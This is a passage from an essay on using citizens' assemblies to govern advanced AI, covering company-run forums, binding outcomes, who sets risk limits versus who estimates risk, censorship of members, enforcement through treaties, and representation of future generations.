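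The main doubts about company forums are whether the results bind the company and who chooses the subject, rather than whether such forums are feasible. In *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums*, Meta (2022) promised to respond publicly to the recommendations but said in advance that they would not be binding. Meta had also chosen the subject, which was bullying in virtual worlds and not whether it should build them. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) describes other deliberative projects, commissioned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's shows how little such a project commits a company to. In 2023, the company trained a model on principles chosen with the help of about 1,000 Americans, and in some areas the model was less biased than the standard one. But as Landemore complains, a small internal team wrote the new constitution for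 Anthropic's Claude models in January 2026, with input from the model and some outside experts.

*Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) offers milestones for judging how democratic such a process is. For a launch, it matters most whether the result is binding, as two national assemblies show. In 2017, Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and voters ended it in a binding referendum the following year, with 66 percent in favour. France's climate convention made 149 proposals, which the president had promised to pass on "without filter", but the government dropped or weakened many of them. The members later rated its response 3.3 out of 10.

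### Who sets the limit and who measures the risk

In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes that the assembly decide what society values and how much risk it will bear, while experts diagnose technical problems. This responds to critics who could object that 1,000 people chosen by lot know nothing about neural networks and would take months to learn. The assembly would also set limits on emergency powers in advance, so that officials could act quickly within them, and would review afterwards whether officials had kept to those limits.

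This also answers much of the objection about speed. No assembly could have met in the few days that OpenAI took to assess Astra's cyber abilities, but one that had met a year earlier could have told the company what to do if it could not rule out a critical danger. For the launch itself, eleven weeks is a short delay. About 13 million people die in that time at the present rate. Even if launching without the delay would have saved all of them, waiting would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.16 percentage points. The assembly might not delay the launch at all if its members met while engineers were still testing.

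An assembly that sets the limit on risk and leaves the estimates to experts would also have to decide in advance who counts as an expert and how to treat disagreement among them. Suppose the limit is 2 percent, and five experts put the risk at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 20 percent. The system passes if the assembly uses the median estimate, which is 1 percent, but fails if it uses the mean, which is 5.2 percent. Technical facts can't settle which to use, because the choice depends on how seriously to take a worried minority.

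It would also have to decide what the limit applies to. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), the catastrophic risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that a small, unrepresentative group of scholars in their field has defined existential risk according to its own ideals, which include advanced technology and an enormous future population. By the usual definition, a peaceful world that gives up superintelligence forever might count as an existential catastrophe, though many people would call it a success. Cremer and Kemp want to separate the study of extinction from such ideals, bring in people with different values, and give the public more say.

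Their criticism means that experts could settle much of the question by choosing what to measure. An assembly could ask them for separate estimates of the chance that everyone dies, that people permanently lose control, and that humanity stays as it is, and then judge for itself how bad each would be. The criticism does not show that the danger from AI is exaggerated, because people who reject every grand vision of the future can still object to being killed.

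Better training for the members would not remove the experts' influence. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a proposed American council of 100 people who would spend three months learning about AI before choosing between constitutions for AI systems. This is a serious answer to the objection that members know too little about AI, but experts from government and industry would prepare the lessons.

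AI facilitators and summaries give companies with a stake in the outcome another way to influence it, because those companies own the best models. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. She suggests having several models check each other, though a few companies would still control them all. Public-interest AI, which Tang has championed, would be a better remedy if someone funded it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) is more hopeful and expects AI tools to let assemblies grow beyond their old limit of tens or hundreds of people. But going from 1,000 members to 100,000 reduces only the random error, from 3 percentage points to 0.3. If the model that summarises members' views is biased by 5 points, that bias would remain in the larger assembly.

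### Censorship, enforcement and people not yet born

Members who live under a dictatorship may be afraid to say what they think. Recruiters for the 2021 assembly on climate change found it difficult to approach strangers in authoritarian countries about a political event, and AI is a more dangerous subject because governments believe their power depends on it. This fear could change the result. If 17 percent of members, roughly China's share, came from one such country and all voted no because they thought their government wanted them to, a proposal that 60 percent of the other members supported would get 49.8 percent of the vote.

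Leaving those countries out would be worse because, by V-Dem's count, it would exclude most of the world's people. Organisers could protect the vote by using secret ballots, keeping members anonymous and holding the sessions abroad, but these measures can't give a member information that her government has kept from her all her life. Publishing the totals for each region would help everyone see whether the result depended on one suspiciously unanimous group.

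Enforcement is a harder problem, because an assembly has no police. Landemore hopes that countries and companies that ignored the public's principles would lose diplomatic credibility and access to chips and joint safety research. That might restrain a middle power, but probably not a company or government that expected superintelligence to make it unbeatable.

An assembly doesn't need enforcement powers of its own if a body that has them promises to wait for its decision. The United States and China could agree to a halt, enforce it themselves, and write into the treaty that they may lift it only after a world assembly has set the acceptable level of risk and independent scientists have found that a system stays within it. Either government could still break the treaty, but it would have to do so openly. A company could make a similar promise on a smaller scale. Democracy Without Borders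 describes a proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas to add a citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or replace the appointed members with one. If the company's charter gave that assembly a veto, it would have real power without a treaty, though only over one developer.

People who are not yet born can't vote, attend or object, but a global assembly could include their interests in one of two ways. It could appoint a commissioner to speak for future generations, as Wales has, or it could ask some members to take the place of future people, as the Japanese town of Yahaba did. Some Yahaba residents put on ceremonial robes and planned the town's future as if they were living there in 2060. They were more willing than the other groups to make sacrifices now for the sake of later residents.

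How many seats future people should have is less clear. Wales and Yahaba can assume that there will be later residents, whereas launching advanced AI could determine whether anyone is born at all. If Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 possible future people on Earth is right, they would outnumber everyone alive by more than a million to one, so allocating seats by population would make the votes of living people irrelevant. If future people had no seats, only the goodwill of the living would protect them. A reasonable compromise might be to give them a few representatives who could speak and demand a second vote, but not decide the outcome.
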